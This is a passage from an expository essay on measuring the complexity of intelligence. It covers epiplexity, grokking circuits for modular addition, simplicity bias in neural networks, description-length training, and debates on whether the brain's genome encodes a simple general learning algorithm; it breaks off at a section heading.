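Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity in January 2026 to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. It is based on two-part description length, which adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data with the model's help. Let X be a random source of data, such as a collection of texts, and let T be a limit on running time. Among all programs that can both sample from a probability distribution and compute its probabilities within time T, choose the one that makes the total shortest:

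```
P* = argmin_P { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

S_T(X) = |P*|        H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]
```

The epiplexity, S_T, is the length of the best program. The time-bounded entropy, H_T, is the part of the data that still looks random to this observer.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program assigns all strings equal probability and a longer program does no better. A repeating pattern is low in both. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also counts as random, despite its low K, and Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity is close to constant.

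To measure epiplexity, researchers train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and estimate the length of each network with prequential or requential coding. They then choose the network that gives the shortest total description within the time limit, which covers both decoding the network and running it on the data. The estimate is for the best neural network they tried, and another kind of program could do better. Prequential estimates are usually several times the requential ones, though the two methods mostly rank datasets the same way.

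The clearest results come from elementary cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which each cell updates at every step based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which they learned quickly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. Rule 30 was effectively random for all of them, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. On rule 54 they kept improving as they trained, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so K hardly distinguishes them.

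Epiplexity is also much higher for text than for images. With 5 billion tokens of each, over 99 per cent of the information in the small images was random. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computation, the formula above gives about 11 gigabytes of epiplexity and 330 gigabytes of entropy. A trillion tokens of 32 × 32 pixel images would have about 0.6 gigabytes of epiplexity.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games, putting the final position either before or after the moves. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first order had more epiplexity. After further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles equally accurately, but those trained with the position first were better at judging who was ahead.

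The mathematical support is weaker than the experimental evidence. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, that lower bound is on the order of 40 bits, far below 11 gigabytes.

Unlike depth, epiplexity measures how much a player must store if it can't repeat AlphaZero's training. What AlphaZero discovered about openings, tactics and the value of pieces can take far more information to describe than the rules of chess. But if T is long enough for the whole training run, the short training program qualifies, and the epiplexity of AlphaZero's play is small.

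Finzi and colleagues saw such a drop in another experiment with rule 54, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Their best strategy was to learn the patterns that move across the row and what happens when they collide, and their epiplexity at first rose with more computation. Other networks wrote out 16 rows along the way, four steps apart. These did worse with little computation, but beyond a certain budget they suddenly gave the shorter total description and their epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself repeatedly. Writing out only 2, 4 or 8 rows never helped. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data. A simulation of physics might in principle replace the gigabytes of structure in human text, but probably no computer anyone could build could run it.

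## Small tasks: the shortest program and the one a network learns

Nobody can compare the procedure inside a large language model with the shortest program for the same job, because both are unknown. On a small task, the shortest program may be obvious, and researchers can reverse-engineer the trained network. The task they have studied most is modular addition. To add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, one adds them and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. In Python this is `(a+b)%113`, which has nine characters, or 72 bits.

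Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network has roughly 227,000 parameters, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. A table of all the answers would take only 87,000 bits, so the network had ample room to memorise the training pairs. It had done so after about 1,400 passes through them, but it still failed on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those unseen pairs did not rise to almost 100 per cent until around the 10,000th pass. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

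### Addition as rotation

The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes before 6. Nanda and colleagues found that it learns to place the numbers around circles and to add them as angles, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The method has four steps:

1. A lookup table converts *a* into the cosine and sine of the angle *wa*, and *b* into those of *wb*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle.
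2. The middle layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), as the trigonometric identities for sums of angles prescribe.
3. The output layer gives every candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

With *k* = 1, the number 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. This is the right answer because 50 + 80 − 113 = 17, and removing a full turn of 360 degrees is equivalent to subtracting 113.

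As a Python program, the method looks like this:

```
def add(a, b):
    def score(c):
        total = 0
        for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):
            w = 2*pi*k/113
            x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)
            y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)
            total += x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c)
        return total
    return max(range(113), key=score)
```

The five frequencies are the ones in the trained network. On a single circle, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so slight errors could change which answer scores highest. But numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. With five circles of equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

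This program is about 330 characters long, or 2,600 bits. The one-line version is 72 bits, and the network's file is 7 million bits. All three compute the same function, whose K is at most about 72 bits.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account in several ways. Nearly all the weight in the lookup table is on six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers use five of those. The middle layer has 512 ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and 433 of these each respond mainly to one frequency. The best evidence comes from deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the activity they removed was slightly harmful noise.

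### Clocks and pizzas

Later work has corrected the second step. To add angles as the identities prescribe, a network has to multiply numbers that depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention and ReLU layers but didn't explain how the ReLU layer contributes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that networks without learned attention use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on the line at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, so the network only has to double that angle. It can do this without that multiplication by using absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

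The Pizza algorithm fails when the two points are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction. Using more circles compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network for addition modulo 59 to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Its units together approximate an integral:

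```
∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),   φ from −π to π
```

The right-hand side is the score from step 3. Each unit has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. More units give narrower rectangles and a better approximation. The layer is large because it repeats one simple operation many times, so it is as simple as a loop if we count only distinct parts.

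Trained networks may not actually use the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks had nearly identical internal geometry, which matched the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

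*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description that covers all these networks. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, though less sharply, and the correct answer is the one in every group. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with learned lookup tables matched this logarithmic growth over a wide range of moduli.

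How tidy a network looks also depends on how we describe it. Networks that learn to multiply modulo 113 had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to arranging the numbers around a circle in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the network's computation again uses only a few frequencies, and it multiplies by rotating around the circle.

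### Why training finds rotations

The one-line program is short because Python has integers, addition and remainders built in. A transformer, as a reference machine, has lookup tables, weighted sums and ReLU units, so the network has to construct the remainder from those. Cosines suit this machine well because they wrap around without any test for whether the sum has passed 112, and because once the network has the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), it can compute the scores for all 113 candidates with a single multiplication by a fixed matrix.

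But the transformer could implement a much smaller algorithm. Suppose the lookup table stored each number as itself, so that the network could compute the plain sum *s* = *a* + *b*. The difference ReLU(*s* − 112) − ReLU(*s* − 113) is 0 for sums up to 112 and 1 for larger ones. Subtracting 113 times this difference from *s* gives the answer *x*, and the score 2*cx* − *c*² is highest at *c* = *x*. Three of the 512 units would be enough. Zhong and colleagues found some networks that arranged the numbers along lines or other curves, but circles are the usual result.

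This is probably because the smaller circuit is useless until it is almost finished. All 113 stored values must be in the right order and evenly spaced, and the threshold must be in exactly the right place. By contrast, even a faint wave at any frequency shifts the scores slightly towards the right answer. Silva's programs with 100 hidden choices showed how much such partial credit helps a search.

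*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how the waves grow. At the start of training, each unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and most closely aligned between the unit's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest. Each unit therefore ends up with a single frequency, largely determined by its random starting weights. Individual units give noisy answers, but their phases are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the output layer adds the answers together.

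The finished arrangement is also easy to reach, because no unit needs a particular phase. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if every unit has cosine weights with random input phases and matching output weights, the network gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the order in which such frequencies appear, and notes that researchers have found similar features in large language models doing arithmetic.

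Nanda and colleagues found that the network gives up its memorised answers only with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, or some other form of regularisation. The rotation circuit forms gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low. Weight decay then removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains this as a competition between two circuits that differ in how efficiently they use their weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that already generalises goes back to memorising when its training set becomes too small.

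DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the same change in bits. They rounded and simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the network never generalised. Compressing the raw weights with a standard compressor shows almost none of this, because most of their bits are noise left over from the random start. Even the best compressed networks were too large to yield a mathematical guarantee of good performance on new pairs, so they were still far longer than the one-line program.

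### Do networks favour simple functions?

Engineers add weight decay, but networks may also be biased toward simple functions without it. If far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, training would tend to arrive at a simple function merely because those settings are more numerous.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this without any training. Their network had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Its outputs for all 128 possible inputs form a 128-bit string, one of 2¹²⁸ possible strings. They drew the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each string came up.

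If all strings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and none would be likely to turn up twice. Instead some came up again and again. From the shape of the distribution, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and all the common strings were simple. This fits a bound from algorithmic information theory:

```
P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)
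```

P(f) is the probability of the function f, a and b are constants that depend on the network's design, and K̃ is a computable stand-in for K. The formula closely resembles the universal prior.

For K̃ they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from the theory of file compression. To compute it, one reads the string from left to right, cuts it into phrases that have not occurred before, and counts the phrases. The string 010101… has a very low count because everything after the second digit repeats what came earlier, whereas a string of coin tosses keeps producing new phrases.

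This stand-in is much weaker than K because it detects little besides repetition, so it would rate the binary digits of π/4 as complex. But for a string of only 128 bits, K itself depends too much on the reference machine to mean much. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept that Lempel–Ziv complexity is not fundamental. They find similar correlations with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and leave open which measure best captures regularity in the real world.

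Another objection is that the bias could be towards functions that give the same output for nearly every input, which are simple by almost any standard. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that random networks do favour such functions. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a further bias towards low Lempel–Ziv complexity among functions with the same balance of 0s and 1s. The 2019 paper also reports that this further bias is weaker when the random weights come from a uniform distribution rather than a bell curve.

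The argument is weakest in the step from random networks to trained ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks roughly evenly among all the weights that fit the data. If so, and if most of those weights implement the simple function, a network trained on modular addition should generalise without regularisation. In the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, unregularised networks memorised the training data and never generalised. Either training does not sample evenly, or the memorising functions occupy more of the weight space than the simple one. In both cases, the bias towards simple functions seen in random networks was too weak to lead training to a rule with a 72-bit program.

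### A description length for transformers

If the built-in preference is unreliable, engineers could write a preference for short programs into the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, worked out what such an objective should guarantee. The objective is a two-part description length, with the network's weights as the model and the correct answers as the data. The length of the weights depends on how one encodes them, and an arbitrary encoding may give a simple rule a long description.

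For an ideal encoding, the smallest achievable total is at most a constant above that of any other encoding, whatever the data. No single transformer can reach this ideal, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited context, and some programs need more time or memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of ever larger transformers. They call its objective asymptotically optimal if the minimum for each member is no more than a constant above

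```
min over f of { K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f) }
```

K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within the time and memory limits R, and it falls towards K(f) as those limits increase. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the answers Y to the questions X.

To prove that such objectives exist, they constructed a transformer that simulates a universal computer. The program is a series of special tokens placed before the input, and most of the other weights act as an interpreter. Weights that encode a program of *n* bits then take *n* bits plus a constant to describe. They also designed a version of the objective that ordinary training methods can minimise. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and penalises the weights less when they cluster around a few shared values.

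The test was parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. In Python this is `sum(x)%2`. Transformers usually learn parity for strings of the lengths they were trained on but fail on longer ones. Shaw and colleagues trained one transformer in the usual way and one with the new objective, both from random weights. They also built a solution by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, and trained it further with the new objective.

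| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution takes 870 bits and works on longer strings. Starting from random weights, the standard optimiser stopped at a solution more than 3,000 times as long that did little better than chance on longer strings. The objective scores the hand-built solution much better, so the failure was in the search. The difficulty of parity for transformers can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened when a small network only had to copy its input. There the shared values had merged into a single broad cluster, and weights in one cluster take many bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues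 suggest looking for optimisers that prevent this, or for other objectives of the same kind.

Their guarantee has the usual weakness that the constant includes the size of an interpreter. Simulating a universal computer also wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations at once, which the rotation method puts to good use.

### Solving puzzles by compression

Minimising description length from random weights has worked better on a set of visual puzzles, the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University published a system called CompressARC in March 2025 and described it further in their paper *ARC-AGI Without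 Pretraining*. CompressARC starts each puzzle without having been trained on any other.

For each puzzle, CompressARC trains a new network with 76,000 parameters, starting from random weights. The network receives random noise and has to output all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. Its loss estimates the number of bits needed to reproduce the known grids, which is the information the noise has to carry plus the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. The loss doesn't directly constrain the missing grid, so the network fills it in by whatever rule lets it describe the rest of the puzzle in few bits. This is Solomonoff's idea of prediction on a very small scale, with a neural network in place of all programs.

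CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles and about 35 per cent of the easier training set. Large pretrained models do far better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent in December 2025 on a separate, partly secret set of puzzles from the same benchmark, at about $12 a puzzle. CompressARC solved 4 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark.

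Even so, 20 per cent is remarkable for a system whose only data are the few grids of the puzzle it is solving. It is less clear how much of this result is due to compression. Liao and Gu designed the network for these puzzles, so it treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a grid alike and has operations for moving information in straight lines. These choices make many of the puzzles' rules short to express, just as Python's remainder operator makes modular addition short to write. Shaw and colleagues gave their optimiser no comparable help with parity.

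### Counting mechanisms instead of bits of program

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, have adapted description length for that purpose. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a measure called mechanistic description length. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to use as few components as possible for each input and to make each component as simple as possible.

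A component is simple here if its matrices have low rank, meaning that a few columns and rows are enough to reconstruct them. A full 512 by 128 matrix contains 65,536 weights, but if it has rank 1, 640 numbers are enough to specify it. A description of what the network does with a particular input must include which components are active and what each contains.

Suppose a network consists of 10,000 components of rank 1 and uses ten of them on a typical input. Naming the ten takes about 133 bits. At 16 bits per number, the contents of those ten take about 100,000 bits, and the contents of all 10,000 take about 100 million. A program that reproduces the network has to include every component, or some shorter way of generating them, however rarely each is active. Mechanistic description length counts only the components in use, so a composite system with thousands of specialised procedures can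 have a low score.

If a short program generated all 10,000 components, K would be small, but the mechanistic description of each input would be as long as before. In this respect, the mechanistic measure is closer than K to what an engineer means by a simple machine.

So far the method works on small networks. Braun and colleagues tested it on toy models whose mechanisms they knew in advance, and it recovered those mechanisms. But it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more robust successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. The new method starts from rank-1 components, learns to predict which ones matter for each input, and randomly switches off the others to check that the output stays the same.

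On modular addition, the measure could rank a lookup table as simpler than rotation. Rotation uses all five frequencies for every pair of numbers, while a network that stored each of the 12,769 answers in its own component would need only one component at a time, plus 14 bits to identify it. By K, the rule is much simpler, at 72 bits compared with 87,000 for the table. Braun and colleagues avoid this problem by using the measure only to compare descriptions of the same network.

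## The human brain: a small genome and many specialised circuits

The human brain can perform a wide range of tasks, yet the human genome would fit on a memory stick. Some people conclude from this that general intelligence has a simple core. Others point to the brain's specialised circuits, such as the one for recognising faces, and conclude that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities.

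### Genome and wiring in bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits, so the genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) worked out how long a full list of the brain's connections would be. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes 37 bits. At a thousand connections per neuron, the list would have 10¹⁴ entries and take up 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is 600,000 times the size of the genome.

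The list could be shorter, because the order of a neuron's thousand targets doesn't matter and a code that ignores it needs only about 28 bits per connection. Any regularity in the wiring would shorten it further. But the list leaves out how strong each connection is, and recording that would take more bits.

Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes at most 90,000 bits (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The worm's genome could hold that table about 2,000 times over. The human genome is about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

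So the human genome can't list the brain's connections and must instead contain rules for making them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* describes a more elaborate mechanism. As cells divide, related cells end up with similar patterns of gene activity, and these patterns vary gradually across the developing brain. Growing nerve fibres can follow these gradients like a network of roads.

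### Kurzweil and Myers

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's complexity from the size of the genome. He started with about 800 million bytes and reckoned that compression would reduce them to 50 million. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. That is about three times the length of the factoring package CADO-NFS.

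The biologist PZ Myers attacked this estimate in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in August 2010. He argued that the genome is the data and the program is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their environment. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids. Biologists can't work out its function from its sequence, so they had to discover by experiment how it interacts with several other proteins.

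Kurzweil replied that the estimate was an argument from information theory that the brain's design is simpler than people think, not a plan for reverse-engineering the brain. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with one module of four neuron types occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers objected that the amount of information that starts a process does not limit how complex the process becomes. Counting the transistors in a processor, for example, would not show that all the software it runs is simple.

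Both have a point, and Kolmogorov complexity helps to separate them. A genome is a program for a particular reference machine, the living cell. To run it on an ordinary computer, one would need an interpreter, which here means a simulation of the egg cell, its chemistry and the womb. The bound for an adult brain therefore has several terms, much like the one for a trained network:

```
K(adult wiring) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg cell and womb)
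                  + K(experience) + K(chance events) + c
```

Myers's analogy with software is about experience. What a person has learned comes from outside the genome, and the genome's size doesn't limit it. Chance may add even more information. If each of the 10¹⁴ connections depended on a single random event with two equally likely outcomes, the information from chance alone would be 16,000 times the size of the genome.

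But the random details probably don't matter much individually. Myers insists that no two neurons in the cortex are alike and that a brain of identical neurons would not work. Even so, a simulation could generate the differences from a short random seed, as Karpathy's microgpt does with its starting weights. Only the genome and the cell that reads it are essential to the design of a brain that is ready to learn, and Kurzweil's argument applies to that design.

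However, the bound has little practical use. Nobody has written the interpreter, so its length is unknown, and simulating every protein in a developing brain would be extremely slow. Comparing the genome to a million lines of code is also misleading, because the compressed genome would not be readable source code, and nobody knows whether a program of that length could do the brain's work at a reasonable speed.

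### Networks grown from a small genome

Animals can do a lot without learning it first. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their own species digs. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate and so must be encoded in the genome. He calls the mismatch in size between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck".

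Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small neural network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a label, ten bits long for the simplest task. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the large network.

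During training, the large network learns the task for a few steps, then the small network learns to roughly reproduce the resulting weights. The large network resumes training from this rough copy. Over many rounds, this favours weights that both do the task well and follow a short rule.

The table gives the scores of large networks that came straight from the small network, without any further training.

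| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

For the digits, 1,973 numbers were enough to generate a network of 636,010. On the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running cheetah, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression. But cheetahs controlled by the compressed networks ran normally, whereas those controlled by uncompressed ones often learned to tumble or slide on their backs. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by half, the compressed networks also adapted faster.

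These figures are far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain. Larger networks may allow more compression, because label length grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten bits can label about a thousand neurons, and 37 bits are enough for a whole human brain. These experiments don't show whether a brain that size can do anything useful with such short wiring rules.

They also show that finding a small genome can take a lot of computation. Obtaining the genome for the digits required training the large network for 500 rounds, with 10,000 images in each.

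A genome can store abilities without storing a better way to learn. On the photographs, the compressed networks started with a higher score but learned no faster than other networks with the same score. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. But transferring a genome from the photographs to house numbers worked as well as copying all the weights, with 92 times fewer values.

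A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found equally good but far more compressed solutions to parity and to a simpler memory task. With direct training, the weights within each module were harder to compress for the simpler task than for parity. A trained network's apparent complexity is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of its task.

### One learning algorithm for the whole cortex

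Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that what the genome mainly provides is a learning algorithm. In June 2025, Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which AI researchers have yet to discover. The argument has three parts:

- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers.
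- Anyone who doubts this still has to accept that the algorithm of the whole brain fits in the genome.
- Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet the same human brain that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

The genome's size is the weakest of these. Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes is about 70 times the length of nanochat, the code that trains a small chat model. A learning algorithm of that size could have thousands of distinct parts.

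The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence, because it suggests that the same parts do many jobs. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* collects experiments that support this uniformity. In one, published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That area developed the kind of edge detectors found in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

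But learning also happens outside the cortex. Commenters on Byrnes's essay pointed out that animals need the cerebellum to learn to blink at a signal that comes just before a puff of air, and the amygdala to learn fear. One commenter, who has built models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures below the cortex), thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, what AI lacks is more likely to be in the brain's older regions.

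Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each would have had to be useful when it appeared. Byrnes replied that the cortex is the crucial part, and that the other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to AI researchers, who use several kinds of learning that also occur in the brain. An engineer also wouldn't have to copy parts that an AI doesn't need, such as the one that determines which muscles contract when a person vomits.

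One commenter suspected that the cell and the womb supply parts of the algorithm that aren't in the genome. Byrnes answered that the genome also specifies the cell and the womb. This is largely true, though a simulation would still need a description of the first cell.

Another objection is that unknown mechanisms tend to look simpler than known ones. One commenter argues that people looking for a simple core of intelligence overlook the one they already have, the transformer and its training method, which are simple by any reasonable standard. In the commenter's view, these seem messy next to the cortex because we know their details and not the cortex's. Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works and that there are dozens of conflicting theories. So the uniformity of the cortex suggests that its algorithm has few parts for the range of things it learns, but nobody can yet count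 them.

### Compact and ensemble intelligence

DragonGod's essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two hypotheses about whether general intelligence needs many parts. The compact hypothesis is that there are non-composite algorithms that work efficiently across the domains that matter in the real world. The ensemble hypothesis is that such algorithms don't exist or are hopelessly inefficient, and that general intelligence has to combine many narrow methods.

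DragonGod thinks the human brain is an ensemble, and the main evidence comes from face recognition. Adults with damage to a particular region of the visual system can no longer tell faces apart, although most can still recognise objects. This is called prosopagnosia, or face blindness. In a very rare opposite condition, people recognise faces but not objects. If one general method handled all images, damage should not impair one ability and largely spare the other.

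DragonGod sees perceptual narrowing as further evidence of specialisation. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another study, white infants recognised faces from four ethnic groups at three months, but only faces from their own group at nine months. DragonGod had not expected even the machinery for recognising faces to be this specialised.

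However, we would also expect narrowing from a general learner that adapts to the faces it sees. The babies start with the broader ability and lose it through experience. Face blindness shows that the adult brain has a specialised part for faces, but it does not show whether that part comes from the genome or from experience.

Part of face recognition seems to be innate. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight, according to Zador, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions that humans respond to face-like shapes even in the womb. Zador proposes that the genome provides a scaffold for recognising faces, and each person learns the particular faces.

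DragonGod also mentions the best evidence on the other side. In people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading Braille or processing spoken words. It can't have evolved to process Braille, which is only about 200 years old.

A commenter on DragonGod's essay proposed a class of intelligence that generates its own special-purpose processes, and called it "universally adaptable". It lies between a "simple" agent, which applies one process to every task, and an "ensemble specialized" agent, which is limited to the processes it has. The commenter thought humans were partly adaptable and partly limited to the processes they have. The essay itself cites the circuits that people develop for chess, typing or the piano.

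A universally adaptable agent can have both a short learning rule and a composite trained state. Suppose somebody trains microgpt separately on a thousand different lists, such as names, cities and Pokémon, and keeps all the trained networks. Their weights take up 268 million bits in total. Each network is useful for one list, and deleting the one for names would leave the other 999 abilities intact, much as face blindness can leave a person's other abilities intact. The training code is still only about 48,000 bits long, plus a few lines to loop over the lists.

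The brain is messier than this example, since its specialised circuits share parts and evolution has influenced where some of them develop. But the example shows why we can't infer how complicated the brain's learning rule is from the effects of damage to an adult brain.

### No free lunch

DragonGod's other argument for ensembles comes from the no-free-lunch theorems for search and learning, which show that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. This might seem to imply that no single algorithm can be generally intelligent.

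An example shows what the theorems assume. A row has 1,000 positions, each with a different height. If the heights rise steadily to a single peak and then fall, one can find the peak with about 20 measurements by measuring two neighbours in the middle, discarding the half on the lower side, and repeating. If the heights are shuffled at random, comparing neighbours no longer shows which half contains the peak, and every method that never measures the same position twice needs about 500 measurements on average to reach it.

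The theorems apply exactly only if every shuffled version of a problem is as likely as the original. Almost all shuffled versions are incompressible, so the average is almost entirely over noise. Solomonoff's universal prior instead gives regular worlds a higher probability than irregular ones. The real world has plenty of regularity, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from experience.

The theorems also apply to an ensemble of narrow methods, because the ensemble is itself a search method. Under the same assumption, it does no better than chance. If the theorems ruled out a compact general intelligence, they would rule out the human brain too.

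DragonGod accepts that the world has structure but suggests that it might not have enough for one compact method to work well. On this view, more exploitable structure makes it more likely that one such method will do, and the fact that humans are ensembles is a hint that there is too little. The commenter who proposed the three classes disputed that link between the amount of structure and the simplicity of the method. The best method for a landscape with one broad hill and a lot of noise is simple, even though there is little to exploit. A flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes has a great deal to exploit, but a method has to learn where each spike is. DragonGod also admits that evolution may have got stuck with an ensemble, in which case the human brain is weak evidence about what is possible.

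Zador draws a more modest conclusion from a version of the theorem that applies to learning. Every learning method does badly on some kind of data, so each must contain assumptions about the data it will receive. A compact algorithm could still have assumptions that suit most of the real world.

### Tooby's iron law

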